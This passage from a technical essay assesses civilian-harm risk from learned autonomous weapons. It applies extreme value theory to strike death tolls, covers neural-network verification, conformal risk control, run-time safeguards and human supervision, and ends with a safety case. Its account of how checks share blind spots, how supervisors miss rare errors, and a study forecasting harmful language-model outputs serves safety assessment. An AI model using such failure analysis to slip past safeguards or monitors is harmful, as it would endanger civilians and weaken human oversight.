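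A count of 20 would be encouraging, but it would provide little evidence about the later stages, because only about two of the 2,000 trials should pass the third threshold and probably none the fourth. If the true probability in each of the last three stages is 0.15 instead of 0.1, the catastrophe rate is 3.4 times the estimate, and these trials would be very unlikely to reveal the discrepancy.

Testers can partly fill this gap by staging the dangerous scenes. They can park a bus with heated dummies inside on a test range, fly the sensors past it under the conditions that caused a simulated failure, and compare the classifier's scores with those from the simulator. If the real bus gets much higher military scores than the simulated one, engineers need to correct the simulated images before anyone relies on the estimate. If the failure doesn't occur on the range, the search may have found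 a fault in the simulator rather than in the weapon.

If testers stage only the scenes that the search found, they check the simulator only where it already predicts failures. They also need trials in places not chosen for their danger, with ordinary traffic and people who are not following a script. Cummings found that developers of driverless cars learned of some kinds of crash only on real roads, which is a good reason to expect surprises in these trials. When the classifier comes close to an error, testers can rebuild the scene in the simulator and see whether the near miss recurs. If the simulator cannot reproduce it, or cannot represent the object that caused it, the estimated catastrophe rate leaves out at least one kind of failure.

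## Estimating how bad the worst failures could be

An authority that wants to limit expected shortfall, or to know how bad the worst day of a campaign might be, has to estimate how many people a catastrophe could kill as well as how often one will happen. Test records usually contain few large death tolls and no very large ones, so analysts have to extrapolate. The standard tool is *extreme value theory*, a branch of statistics that hydrologists apply to floods and insurers to very large claims.

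### Fitting a curve to the largest tolls

In the *peaks-over-threshold* method, an analyst chooses a high threshold *u*, keeps only the tolls above it and subtracts *u* from each. With a threshold of 10, a toll of 34 becomes an excess of 24. Balkema, de Haan and Pickands proved in the 1970s that, for a wide class of quantities, the excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow the *generalised Pareto distribution*. The chance that an excess is larger than *y* is then

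P(*X* − *u* > *y* | *X* > *u*) ≈ (1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale, σ (sigma), sets the typical size of an excess. The shape, ξ (xi), determines how quickly the chance falls as tolls grow. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes e^(−*y*/σ), and every ten additional deaths reduce the chance by the same factor. When ξ is positive, the chance falls more slowly, so very large tolls remain plausible. When ξ is negative, no toll can exceed *u* − σ/ξ.

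The analyst estimates σ and ξ from the recorded excesses. If a share ζ (zeta) of all engagements exceed the threshold, the toll that an engagement exceeds with a small probability *p* is

*x*ₚ = *u* + (σ/ξ) × [(ζ/*p*)^ξ − 1],

and the expected shortfall, which is the average toll in that worst fraction *p*, is

ESₚ = *x*ₚ + (σ + ξ(*x*ₚ − *u*)) / (1 − ξ).

*An Application of Extreme Value Theory for Measuring Financial Risk* (Gilli and Këllezi, 2006) derives both formulas for stock-market losses. The second formula requires ξ to be below 1, because the fitted curve has an infinite average when ξ is 1 or more.

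A low threshold includes ordinary tolls that don't follow the curve, while a high one leaves too few tolls to fit. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) reviews more than 40 ways to choose. A common check is to plot the average amount by which tolls exceed the threshold against the threshold itself, which should give a straight line wherever the curve fits. *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (2023) warns that relying on a single threshold can misstate the uncertainty, so an analyst should at least repeat the calculation with several.

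### How much depends on the shape

Suppose a weapon kills more than ten civilians in 0.2 percent of engagements, and the fitted scale is 8. To find the toll that only one engagement in 100,000 exceeds, an analyst sets *p* to 0.00001, so ζ/*p* is 0.002 / 0.00001 = 200. With a shape of 0.2, the toll is 10 + 40 × (200^0.2 − 1), or about 85 deaths. The expected shortfall is 85 + (8 + 0.2 × 75) / 0.8, or about 114 deaths, but other shapes give very different answers.

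| Shape | Toll exceeded once in 100,000 engagements | Average toll in those worst cases |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 36 | 38 |
| 0 | 52 | 60 |
| 0.2 | 85 | 114 |
| 0.6 | 317 | 797 |

The last two rows are hard to tell apart with a small record. Of 20 tolls above ten deaths, an average of about seven would exceed 20 deaths if the shape were 0.2, and about eight if it were 0.6. The averages above 50 deaths are 0.6 and 2. In large samples, the standard error of the estimated shape is about (1 + ξ)/√*n*, where *n* is the number of excesses. For a shape of 0.2 and 20 excesses, that is 1.2/√20, or 0.27, so the two shapes are only about one and a half standard errors apart. Belzile and Davison treat about 20 excesses as the minimum for fitting the curve, and warn that the estimates can be badly biased in small samples.

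This weapon would need 10,000 engagements, the whole life of the fleet in the running example, to produce 20 such tolls. Its risk is also about 190 times the fleet's tolerance, and a weapon that just met that tolerance would need about 1.9 million engagements to produce as many. The analyst could lower the threshold to one or two deaths to get more data, but would then be assuming that deaths of bystanders beside a tank follow the same curve as deaths from attacks on full buses. Those are different kinds of failure, and there is little reason to expect one to predict the size of the other.

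### Two extrapolations from other fields

The uncertainty remains large even with good records. *The Peaks–over–Thresholds (POT) Method* (Embrechts, Frey and McNeil, 2005) analysed 2,167 Danish fire losses, of which 109 were above 10 million kroner, and estimated a shape parameter of 0.50 with a standard error of 0.14. For the worst 1 percent of fires, the expected shortfall was 58 million kroner, with an interval from 42 million to 155 million. This estimate required little extrapolation, because about 20 of the recorded fires fell in that worst 1 percent. The upper end of the interval is much further from the estimate than the lower end, so reporting 58 million plus or minus a fixed amount would obscure how much higher the true value could be.

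A rainfall estimate for the Venezuelan state of Vargas failed much more seriously. In December 1999 about 911 millimetres of rain fell there in three days, and the resulting landslides killed an estimated 30,000 people. Belzile and Davison (2020), in *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes*, report that a curve fitted to the yearly maxima up to 1998 implied such an event about once in 18 million years. The fit assumed that a few decades of daily records from one airport represented what the climate could produce. More sophisticated models gave much more reasonable estimates. The data also left out a warning sign, the 529 millimetres that a neighbouring station reported in one day during floods in 1951. Belzile and Davison also found that generalised Pareto fits to small samples tend to underestimate extreme events when analysts extrapolate too far, an error that would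 favour approval of a weapon.

### Deaths per strike in Gaza and Iraq

No armed force has published a record of civilian tolls from learned autonomous weapons, so the nearest evidence comes from strikes that people ordered. Airwars' *Patterns of harm analysis* covers 606 incidents in Gaza between 7 and 31 October 2023. At least 5,139 civilians died in 551 of them. The analysis compares these incidents with March 2017 in Iraq, previously the deadliest month in Airwars' archive. Airwars did not fit a curve to the death tolls, but its totals are enough to estimate one. For example, 3,929 people died in the 195 Gaza incidents with at least ten deaths, an average of 20.1 per incident, so the average excess over 10 is 10.1. The average excesses over 10 and over 20 together determine the scale and shape of the curve.

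| | Gaza, October 2023 | Iraq, March 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents with at least 10 deaths | 195 | 46 |
| Deaths in those incidents | 3,929 | 1,333 |
| Incidents with at least 20 deaths | 65 | 26 |
| Deaths in those incidents | 2,146 | 1,075 |
| Average excess over 10 | 10.1 | 19.0 |
| Average excess over 20 | 13.0 | 21.3 |
| Estimated scale | 7.9 | 15.3 |
| Estimated shape | 0.22 | 0.19 |

The Gaza curve implies that 64 of the 195 incidents should have killed at least 20 people, and 65 did. But it also implies fewer than one incident with more than 100 deaths, and Airwars recorded at least three, with minimum tolls of 133, 126 and 101. A curve can therefore fit most of the large tolls well and still underestimate the largest ones, which it is meant to estimate. The fit also depends heavily on the two largest incidents, without which the estimated shape parameter would drop from 0.22 to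 0.09.

The counts also have problems. Airwars defines an incident as a moment and place where an explosive weapon reportedly harmed civilians, so one incident can include several strikes. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* (2024) gives a range of 55 to 150 civilian deaths for a July 2024 attack on al-Mawasi that involved a series of air strikes. Small incidents are also easier to miss. A separate count carried by ReliefWeb, the United Nations' humanitarian information service, found an average of 10.1 deaths per harmful air strike in Gaza that October, but it relied on English-language news, and its compilers warned that less harmful strikes may go unreported. Missing small incidents would inflate that average but have little effect on a curve fitted only to tolls above ten.

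Neither source gives the share of all strikes that killed ten or more people, because neither has a full count of harmless strikes. Airwars' figures can therefore help estimate severity but not ζ. They come largely from attacks on homes with weapons that could bring down a building, so an analyst should not use the same scale and shape for a small munition that attacks vehicles on a road.

Using a shape from studies of whole wars would be a worse mistake, because a war can spread to new countries and last for years, while a single explosion can't. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) reports power-law exponents between 1.54 and 1.64 for deaths in three conflict datasets. In the notation used here, these are shapes of about 1.6 to 1.9, for which the expected shortfall is infinite. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) reports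 a similarly heavy tail in 565 armed conflicts, but treats the possible toll as bounded, since no war can kill more people than exist.

*Patterns in Conflict Dynamics in Yemen and Syria* (2026) comes closer by studying deaths per event. It assumes a power law because a model of how groups of fighters form and break up predicts one, and it fits no other curve. According to the paper, the model averages over air strikes and ground clashes, and some recorded events combine several incidents. The fit is therefore weak evidence about how many people one kind of munition could kill in a single event.

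### Counting the people within reach

Gilli and Këllezi consider only shape values of zero or more suitable for financial returns, because one generally can't set an upper limit on financial losses. Deaths from one explosion can't exceed the number of people within its reach. If at most 60 people can be within reach of a warhead, neither the toll exceeded once in 100,000 engagements nor the expected shortfall can be above 60, which rules out both 114 and 797.

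The cap also limits the average number of deaths from these engagements, without any assumption about the shape of the tail. If at most 0.2 percent of engagements kill more than ten people, and none can kill more than 60, those engagements cause at most 0.002 × 60 = 0.12 deaths per engagement when averaged over all engagements, or 1,200 over 10,000 engagements. For a fleet that just met the tolerance in the running example, the same calculation gives a limit of about six expected deaths from catastrophic engagements over its whole life. Testers still have to establish how often engagements kill more than ten people.

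Engineers can measure a warhead's reach on a test range. It is harder to establish how many people are within that reach, and an ordinary population table can be far too low. Airwars found that extended families in Gaza typically gathered in whichever home or apartment block they thought safest. Its *Civilian Casualties* reports that at least 101 people died in one alleged strike on the al-Taj building and its surroundings in October 2023. A cap on civilian harm should therefore be based on how many people could fit within the warhead's reach, rather than how many normally live there. In dense housing, the cap may be too high to help much, and if an explosion could bring down a building, it has to include everyone inside. The cap also fails if the munition sets off stored explosives, as happened in Mosul.

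For a small warhead used on open roads, a cap of this kind is probably more reliable than any estimate from a fitted tail, which depends on disasters that nobody has seen yet. An inspector can check the cap before the first engagement.

### When one fault triggers many engagements

A cap on the deaths from each engagement does not by itself limit the total harm from a fault that every copy of the weapon shares. Suppose each munition can kill at most 12 people and the force uses 100 munitions a day. If haze makes the classifier mistake buses for troop carriers, the munitions could kill up to 1,200 people that day without any of them exceeding its cap. If nobody notices for three days, they could kill up to 3,600. The most people a shared fault could kill is the cap per engagement multiplied by the number of engagements before someone stops the weapons.

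A tail fitted to single engagements has the same gap. Belzile and Davison's review describes how early users of the peaks-over-threshold method handled clusters by keeping only the largest value in each. That makes sense for a flood, when an engineer wants to know how high the river will rise. For the weapons, it would keep only the largest toll from the day of haze, 12, and discard the day's other tolls.

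Analysts can instead fit the curve to total deaths per day, but this leaves far fewer observations. A fleet that carries out 10,000 engagements at 100 a day provides only 100 daily totals, perhaps none from a day with haze. Limiting how many munitions may be active at once is more dependable, because it restores a cap that doesn't rely on the fault being rare. If operators activate ten at a time and check the results before activating the next ten, a fault could kill at most 120 people before it is caught, provided the first check finds the deaths.

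### Forecasting rare behaviour from a smaller sample

Extreme value theory can also forecast the frequency of failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used it to predict from much smaller tests how language models would behave in use. Jones and colleagues measured the probability that each request would produce a harmful answer, which can be tiny without being zero, whereas an ordinary test records only whether the request produced one. They then used the ten riskiest requests in a small test to forecast how risky the worst request in a larger set would be.

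"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" estimates the risk *q* of a harmful response that only one request in *n* exceeds. It assumes that each tenfold increase in *n* multiplies −ln *q* by the same factor. Testers could apply this method to simulated engagements. Suppose one scene in 100 has at least a 1 percent chance of ending in an attack on a bus, and one in 1,000 has at least a 5 percent chance. Then −ln *q* falls from 4.61 to 3.00, a factor of 0.65. If the pattern continues, one scene in 10,000 would have at least a 14 percent chance, and one in 100,000 at least a 28 percent chance. The testers would have a warning even if the weapon had not attacked a bus in any of their runs.

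Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against requests they had held back. In the main test, on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, they used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, but the average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the risk in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the requests.

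Ten data points are half of Belzile and Davison's minimum. The method can work with so few because it assumes that the tail of the transformed risks has a shape parameter of zero, rather than estimating it. Jones and colleagues offer a theoretical motivation for this assumption but no proof, and they suggest testing it for each forecast in future work.

The small and large sets also came from the same source, so the results are not evidence about new kinds of requests or users who adapt to the model. The larger sets were at most about a thousand times the size of the smaller ones. An enemy who learns which decoys work, or a move from farmland into a town, would break the assumption behind the forecast.

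Before relying on such a forecast, an armed force could repeat this check in a simulator by using 1,000 scenes to predict how risky the worst of 100,000 will be, then running all 100,000. It is less useful for checking forecasts of the toll, because the toll in a simulated scene depends on how many people the programmers put there. If they never put more than 40 people on a bus, more runs won't show what happens when a bus carries 90.

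## What verification and run-time safeguards can guarantee

Tests and simulations cover a sample of the situations a weapon might encounter. For some software, engineers can also prove that no input in a stated set produces a forbidden output. They can add run-time safeguards, separate checks that block or abort an attack while the weapon is operating. These methods can greatly reduce the risk to civilians, but none can guarantee that the weapon will recognise a civilian object such as a bus.

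### What a verifier proves

A *neural-network verifier* is a program that takes a trained network *f*, a set of inputs *X* and a property, and tries to prove that

for every *x* in *X*, the output *f*(*x*) has the property.

A verifier may find a counterexample (an input in the input set *X* whose output breaks the property), prove that none exists, or run out of time. A proof can cover infinitely many inputs, which testing cannot do.

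Most verifiers start from the range of each input and calculate the range of each neuron's output, layer by layer. Suppose a tiny network takes one number *a* between −1 and 1 and adds the outputs of two neurons. The first outputs *a* when *a* is positive and 0 otherwise. The second outputs −*a* when *a* is negative and 0 otherwise. Each output lies between 0 and 1, so the sum can't be more than 2. This bound is too loose to prove that the sum stays below 1.5.

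The verifier then splits the problem into two cases. If *a* is positive or zero, the second neuron outputs 0, and if *a* is negative, the first neuron outputs 0. The sum is at most 1 in both cases, so the property holds. Engineers call neurons of this kind ReLUs. A network with 300 of them could have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, so a good verifier has to rule out most of them without checking each one.

### Proofs about a collision-avoidance system

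The best-known example is ACAS Xu, an experimental system that tells a drone how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a lot for a certified aircraft computer. Researchers compressed the table into 45 networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs, takes five measurements of the two aircraft's positions, headings and speeds, and scores five options, including a strong left turn and doing nothing.

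Earlier tests on 1.5 million simulated encounters could not rule out a wrong answer between the tested points. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues tried to prove ten properties instead. One was that a network never advises doing nothing when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Their verifier proved this for all 42 networks they checked, in just under eight hours. It found counterexamples to another property in 35 networks, although that behaviour turned out to be acceptable, and it timed out on a few problems. It also rounded its arithmetic, so Katz and colleagues did not claim that its proofs were completely sound.

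These proofs concern single pieces of advice, but a collision depends on a series of them and on how the aircraft responds. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from every possible near-collision to find where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, then two, and so on. They assumed that the sensors were perfect, that the drone obeyed the advice instantly and that the other aircraft only flew straight. Even so, they found cases in which the networks steered the drone into a collision. A proof about a weapon's classifier would leave a similar gap, because the munition could correctly identify a tank, lose track of it and hit a bus behind it.

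### The scale of verification in 2025 and 2026

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. Eight teams entered in 2025 and one withdrew (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). The competition used 25 sets of problems, 16 of them in the main track.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 13 tools took part and that the main track had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94 percent of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network has.

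Small networks account for much of that 94 percent. Nearly a third of the problems involved networks with about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs. The largest classifier was used in only 18 problems, and some of those allowed just one pixel to change.

Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. One new tool did so 955 times, partly because of a late programming error, and the winning tool did so once. An authority that relies on a proof should therefore ask for one that a second, simpler program can check. The organisers hope to require such proofs eventually.

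### Why small pixel changes say little about buses

For image classifiers, the usual property to verify is *robustness*. The verifier takes one picture and proves that the classifier gives the same answer for every picture that differs from it by at most a small amount at each pixel. A typical limit is 2 steps on the 0-to-255 scale for each colour.

If the classifier mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, a proof of robustness shows only that it makes the same mistake on every nearly identical picture. If it identifies the bus correctly, the proof still does not cover the same bus under a layer of mud, with luggage on the roof or from another angle, because those pictures differ by far more than 2 steps. To cover them all, the verifier would need a mathematical description of every possible picture of a bus, which nobody can write.

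Even the narrow property is hard to achieve. Ladner and colleagues list results on tiny pictures of ten kinds of object for classifiers trained specifically to be provably robust. One network classified 83.5 percent of the pictures correctly, but the verifier could prove that the answer was correct and stable under changes of up to 2 steps for only 66 percent. A network trained for changes of up to 8 steps classified 57.2 percent correctly, and the provable share was 35.5 percent.

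Some researchers describe more realistic changes. One set of problems in the competition covers camera movements, but only of about a hundredth of a millimetre or a four-thousandth of a degree. Another uses a second network that generates images of a vehicle ahead from five numbers, such as its distance. A proof can then cover every image the second network can generate from a given range of those numbers. This is a promising way to describe a large set of images, but the proof applies to real buses only if the generated images include everything about buses that affects the classifier.

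Verification is most useful for a weapon when the inputs are a few physical measurements. For example, engineers could realistically prove that a small program never continues an attack when the measured position is outside the permitted area.

### Conformal risk control

When a proof over all inputs is out of reach, developers can adjust the system on recorded cases until its average loss is provably low. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), by Angelopoulos and colleagues, gives a simple method for doing this. The developer chooses a setting λ that makes the system more cautious as it rises, such as the score the classifier must reach before the weapon attacks. The developer also defines a loss for each case, with a maximum of *B*. The method chooses the lowest λ for which

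*n*/(*n* + 1) × (average loss in the *n* calibration cases) + *B*/(*n* + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the highest acceptable average loss. The second term treats the next, unseen case as if it will be as bad as possible.

Suppose the loss is 1 if the weapon would attack a civilian vehicle and 0 otherwise, and α is 1 percent. The developer has 999 calibration cases, so the rule is (wrongful attacks + 1) / 1,000 ≤ 0.01.

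| Score required | Wrongful attacks in 999 cases | Value to compare with 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 25 | 2.6% |
| 0.95 | 12 | 1.3% |
| 0.97 | 9 | 1.0% |
| 0.99 | 4 | 0.5% |

The method selects 0.97. *NL2RCtrl* (2026) explains that, for this method, the most cautious setting must meet the limit in every case. A weapon can always meet the limit by holding fire.

The loss must also never rise as the system becomes more cautious, but a weapon can break this condition. With a stricter threshold, it might skip a tank, fly on to a village and attack a bus there. One remedy, described in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), is to assign each setting the worst loss that occurs at that setting or any stricter one. The developer then has to simulate each case at every stricter setting.

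The developer applies the method to the running tolerance of about 1.05 catastrophes per 100,000 engagements by giving each catastrophe a loss of 1. Even if none of the *n* calibration cases ends in a catastrophe, 1/(*n* + 1) must be below the tolerance, which requires about 95,000 cases. Each catastrophe at the chosen setting raises the requirement by about another 95,000 cases.

The 95,000 cases are a third of the 284,000 clean trials in the ordinary test, but the guarantee is weaker. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that the method averages over both the calibration data and the next case. A weapon with twice the permitted catastrophe rate would still complete 95,000 cases without a catastrophe about 14 percent of the time. The average stays within the limit because other sets of calibration cases would have contained a catastrophe and led to a stricter setting.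 An authority that has only one set of cases and wants to know about a particular weapon should prefer the larger test.

Because this limit applies to an average, a weapon can meet it and still be dangerous in some conditions. Suppose 95 percent of engagements take place by day and 5 percent at dusk, and wrongful attacks make up 0.5 percent of the daytime engagements and 10.5 percent of those at dusk. The overall rate is exactly 1 percent, so the weapon meets its limit, although civilians on the road at dusk face 21 times the daytime risk.

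### What distribution shift does to the guarantee

The guarantee requires *exchangeability*, which means that the calibration cases and the next case are equally likely to have come in any order, like cards in a shuffled deck. Peacetime recordings are not exchangeable with cases from a later war. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) describes this assumption as a limitation of the standard method because real data may violate it.

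If the army in the dusk example starts carrying out half its engagements at dusk, the rate of wrongful attacks rises to 5.5 percent, even though the software and threshold are the same. For very rare failures, a much smaller shift in conditions can push the rate past the tolerance. If one engagement in 1,000 takes place in conditions absent from the calibration cases, and the weapon always fails in those conditions, the catastrophe rate rises by 1 in 1,000, or about 95 times the tolerance.

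### Safeguards that act during an attack

The simplest run-time safeguard is a small program with its own clock and position receiver that ends the attack if the weapon is outside the permitted area or hours, regardless of the classifier's score. It relies on accurate navigation signals and does not protect civilians inside the area.

A more ambitious safeguard is a simple, trusted controller that can override the learned one. *EigenSafe* (Jang, Park et al., 2025) describes a common version in robotics, in which the learned controller acts until a safety score falls too low and a backup takes over. A munition's backup might steer it to a field that people chose before launch. Engineers can prove a good deal about such a manoeuvre, but it has to start in time. If a munition travels at 50 metres a second and needs two seconds to steer clear, a warning in the last 100 metres is too late. The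 backup also needs a trigger, which requires recognising that the target is, say, a bus, and the classifier has already failed to do that.

Another check measures how far an image differs from the training data and blocks the attack if the difference is too large. These detectors can miss unfamiliar images. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019) that models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles rated pictures of house numbers as more typical than their own training photographs. A detector could help with a strange vehicle, but an ordinary bus at dusk may look familiar and still get the wrong label. In war, smoke and damage also make many lawful targets look unfamiliar. If the detector blocks most attacks, commanders will be tempted to loosen its threshold.

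The weapon can also abstain when its confidence score is too low or when two sensors disagree. This prevents attacks when the system is unsure, but not when it is confident and wrong. An abort command can use information that arrives after launch, such as a report that refugees have reached the road, if the radio link works. The munition also needs somewhere safe to go after an abort, because it can still kill civilians if it lands on a house.

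### When safeguards share a blind spot

Suppose a weapon without safeguards causes a catastrophe in 1 in 1,000 engagements, and engineers add a check that catches 99 percent of such failures. If the check is equally likely to catch each failure, the rate falls to 1 in 100,000, just within the tolerance.

Now suppose the check is completely blind to 10 percent of the failures, perhaps because it uses the same camera and dust hides the windows of a bus from both programs. It still catches 99 percent of the rest. The share it misses is

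0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.109.

The risk falls only about 9-fold, to 1 in 9,200, which is ten times the tolerance. A second check with the same blind spot would barely help. Even if it caught 99 percent of the visible failures that the first check missed, the two together would miss slightly more than 10 percent of all failures. A second check would help far more if it used a different sensor, such as radar, instead of analysing the same picture, because its blind spot might then be unrelated to the first check's. If the blind spots were unrelated and the same size, the two checks would miss about 1.2 percent of failures and cut the risk 84-fold.

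Testers can easily overlook a blind spot in a check. To show with 95 percent confidence that the check misses no more than 1 percent of failures, they need about 300 independent failures, and the check must catch them all. If catastrophic failures occur in one engagement in 1,000, observing 300 of them would take about 300,000 engagements. Testers can stage failures with less effort, but only the kinds they know about, and engineers will probably have designed the check to catch those.

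### Proving that the total risk is low

*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan et al., 2025) argues that it is impractical to prove a driverless car or household robot safe in every scenario. It proposes that engineers instead prove that the *residual risk*, the average failure rate over all scenarios, is below a threshold θ, and then keep lowering θ.

In their plan, engineers formally verify whatever region of scenarios they can. For the remaining scenarios, they have to show that

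estimated failure rate + sampling error + system-model error + environment-model error < θ.

The estimate comes from simulation. The system-model error is how much any difference between the simulated machine and the real one changes the failure rate, and the environment-model error is how much any difference between the simulated surroundings and the real ones changes it.

For the running tolerance, θ is 1.05 per 100,000 engagements. Suppose the simulated catastrophe rate is 0.2 per 100,000 and the sampling error is another 0.2, which leaves 0.65 for the two model errors. If attacks on crowded buses account for all the simulated catastrophes, and such buses are ten times as common in the war as in the simulator, the real rate is 2 per 100,000. The environment-model error alone is then 1.8, nearly three times the 0.65 left for both errors.

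The inequality is still useful because developers who apply it must put a number on how wrong their simulator could be. But He and colleagues admit that the model errors are hard to measure, and they offer a research plan rather than a proof about any machine. The plan also suits roads better than battlefields. They treat weather and the behaviour of other drivers as almost independent of the machine. For people who do react to the machine, they assume the worst behaviour within limits drawn from law, regulation and expert knowledge. But civilians change their routes because of a weapon, and an enemy will look for behaviour outside the limits the engineers assumed.

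Jang and colleagues take a different approach and estimate how quickly a robot's chance of remaining safe declines. If the robot starts in situation *x*, the chance that it has not failed after a large number of steps *t* is approximately

*c* × φ(*x*) × γᵗ.

Here φ(*x*) describes how safe the starting situation is compared with others, *c* is a constant, and γ is the factor by which the chance shrinks at each step. γ is called the dominant eigenvalue, hence the name EigenSafe. If each step were one engagement, the running tolerance would require a γ of about 0.99999. EigenSafe learns γ from data, so its estimate would have to be accurate to about five decimal places.

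The researchers tested a related score for individual actions on a robot arm that had to pick up a bowl of almonds and pour them into a pan. They trained it on 150 successful attempts and 203 failures. At each step the software proposed 50 actions, and the robot took the one with the tenth-highest safety score. With this filter, the robot spilled or collided less often than it did without it, and less often than a robot trained only on successes. Always taking the highest-scoring action worked less well, because those actions tended to be unlike anything in the data. In one run without the filter, the score dropped when the robot gripped the bowl badly, before any almonds fell.

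This is encouraging for robots, but each setting had only 20 trials. Even if all 20 were safe, the upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be 14 percent. The mathematics also assumes that the controller stays the same and that the next situation depends only on the current one and the robot's action. An enemy who changes tactics after an attack violates the second assumption, unless the model's description of the situation includes what the enemy has learned. The method also needs many examples of failure, which for a weapon would have to come from simulation. It counts all failures as equally bad, whether they kill one person or forty.

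| Method | What it guarantees | Where the guarantee holds | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-network verification | The output always has the stated property | Every input in a set that engineers can describe mathematically | That real scenes belong to the set, and that the whole weapon is safe |
| Conformal risk control | Average loss is below a limit | New cases exchangeable with the calibration cases | The risk in a particular place, or after conditions change |
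| Area and time limits | No attack continues outside them | Wherever the position and clock readings are correct | That targets inside the area are lawful |
| Trusted backup controller | A safe manoeuvre once it takes over | Situations for which engineers have proved the manoeuvre | That something triggers it in time |
| Detecting unfamiliar inputs | Nothing beyond a measured catch rate | Failures like those in the tests | The catch rate for other failures |
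| Provable probabilistic safety | Total failure rate is below a limit | Operating conditions whose model errors engineers have bounded | How large those errors are in war |
| EigenSafe | Nothing formal, since it learns its estimates | Situations like those in its data | Safety against an adapting enemy |

### Human supervision

Many proposals rely on a person who watches the weapon and can stop it. Supervisors can notice things that no programmer anticipated, but they don't catch every failure, and researchers have measured some of their weaknesses.

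People are more likely to miss things that are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005) found that volunteers searching cluttered pictures for tools missed 7 percent of them when half the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only one picture in 100 did. A supervisor who missed 30 percent of wrong targets would cut the risk only about threefold. A good weapon would choose wrong targets much less often than one time in 100, so its supervisor might miss an even larger share.

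People also rely too much on machines that are usually right. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had volunteers monitor instruments in a simulated flight. When an automated aid failed to point out an event, volunteers with the aid responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without one. They also sometimes followed the aid when accurate instruments contradicted it. The volunteers were students, but the Defense Science Board described something similar among the Patriot crews of 2003, whose training taught them to trust the software.

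Training may reduce over-reliance on artificial intelligence. In a survey for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task. Over-reliance was most common among people who knew a little about artificial intelligence, and it levelled off among those who knew more. A survey task is weak evidence about soldiers under fire.

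People under time pressure can make mistakes even when the computer gives them correct data. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members told the captain it was descending towards them. He had less than four minutes from learning of the aircraft to deciding to fire. Closer attention to the computer's data might have saved the passengers, so simply telling supervisors to distrust the software would be a mistake.

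A person supervising 20 autonomous munitions that each select a target every two minutes would face a new decision every six seconds on average. If a munition attacks unless the supervisor vetoes the target, a distracted supervisor or a jammed radio link removes the safeguard. If it instead aborts whenever the link fails, civilians keep that protection, but the enemy can stop the attack by jamming. Armies want autonomy largely because it lets weapons work despite jamming, so they have a strong reason to choose the less safe design.

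Supervisors are also not independent of the other safeguards if they see the same grainy image the classifier used, with the bus already labeled as a troop carrier. Video from a separate drone, or a call to troops nearby, would give them a better chance of noticing the mistake.

An authority can measure at least part of a supervisor's reliability. Some airport X-ray machines insert images of fake weapons into scans of real luggage, which keeps the staff alert and records how many they catch. An armed force could add recorded footage of buses to supervisors' screens during exercises. If the supervisors stopped 210 of 300 attacks on those buses, the authority could estimate that they would catch about 70 percent of similar errors at that pace. It could not assume the same rate when the supervisors are exhausted, or when dust makes a bus look like a troop carrier to both the weapon and the supervisors.

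## Deciding whether the evidence is enough to field the system

The reviewer who approves or refuses a learned autonomous weapon receives evidence from several teams, such as a count of trials without a failure, a simulated failure rate, and a proof about the program that keeps the munition inside its area. These results rest on different assumptions, and the reviewer has to decide whether together they justify a particular use. In other dangerous industries, engineers set out this reasoning in a *safety case*, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place, with evidence for each step. British offshore oil operators have had to write safety cases since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

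### A safety case for the running example

A short safety case for the fleet that attacks military vehicles might contain the following entries. All the test results are hypothetical.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Over 10,000 engagements, the fleet has at most a 10 percent chance of causing any catastrophe (an engagement that kills ten or more civilians) |
| Operating conditions | Country roads, by day, in clear weather, with a crowd within reach of the explosion in at most 1 engagement in 100 |
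| Tolerance | 1.05 catastrophes per 100,000 engagements |
| Test bound | 3,000 independent field trials near mock crowds, with no catastrophe. The 95 percent upper bound is 1 in 1,000 near crowds, or 1.0 per 100,000 overall |
| Simulation estimate | 0.4 catastrophes per 100,000 engagements |
| Safeguards | A formally verified program ends attacks outside the permitted area and hours, and a radar check blocks some attacks on buses |
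| Assumptions | The share of engagements near crowds is right, the enemy uses no decoys, no explosion away from a crowd can kill ten people, and the software stays the same |
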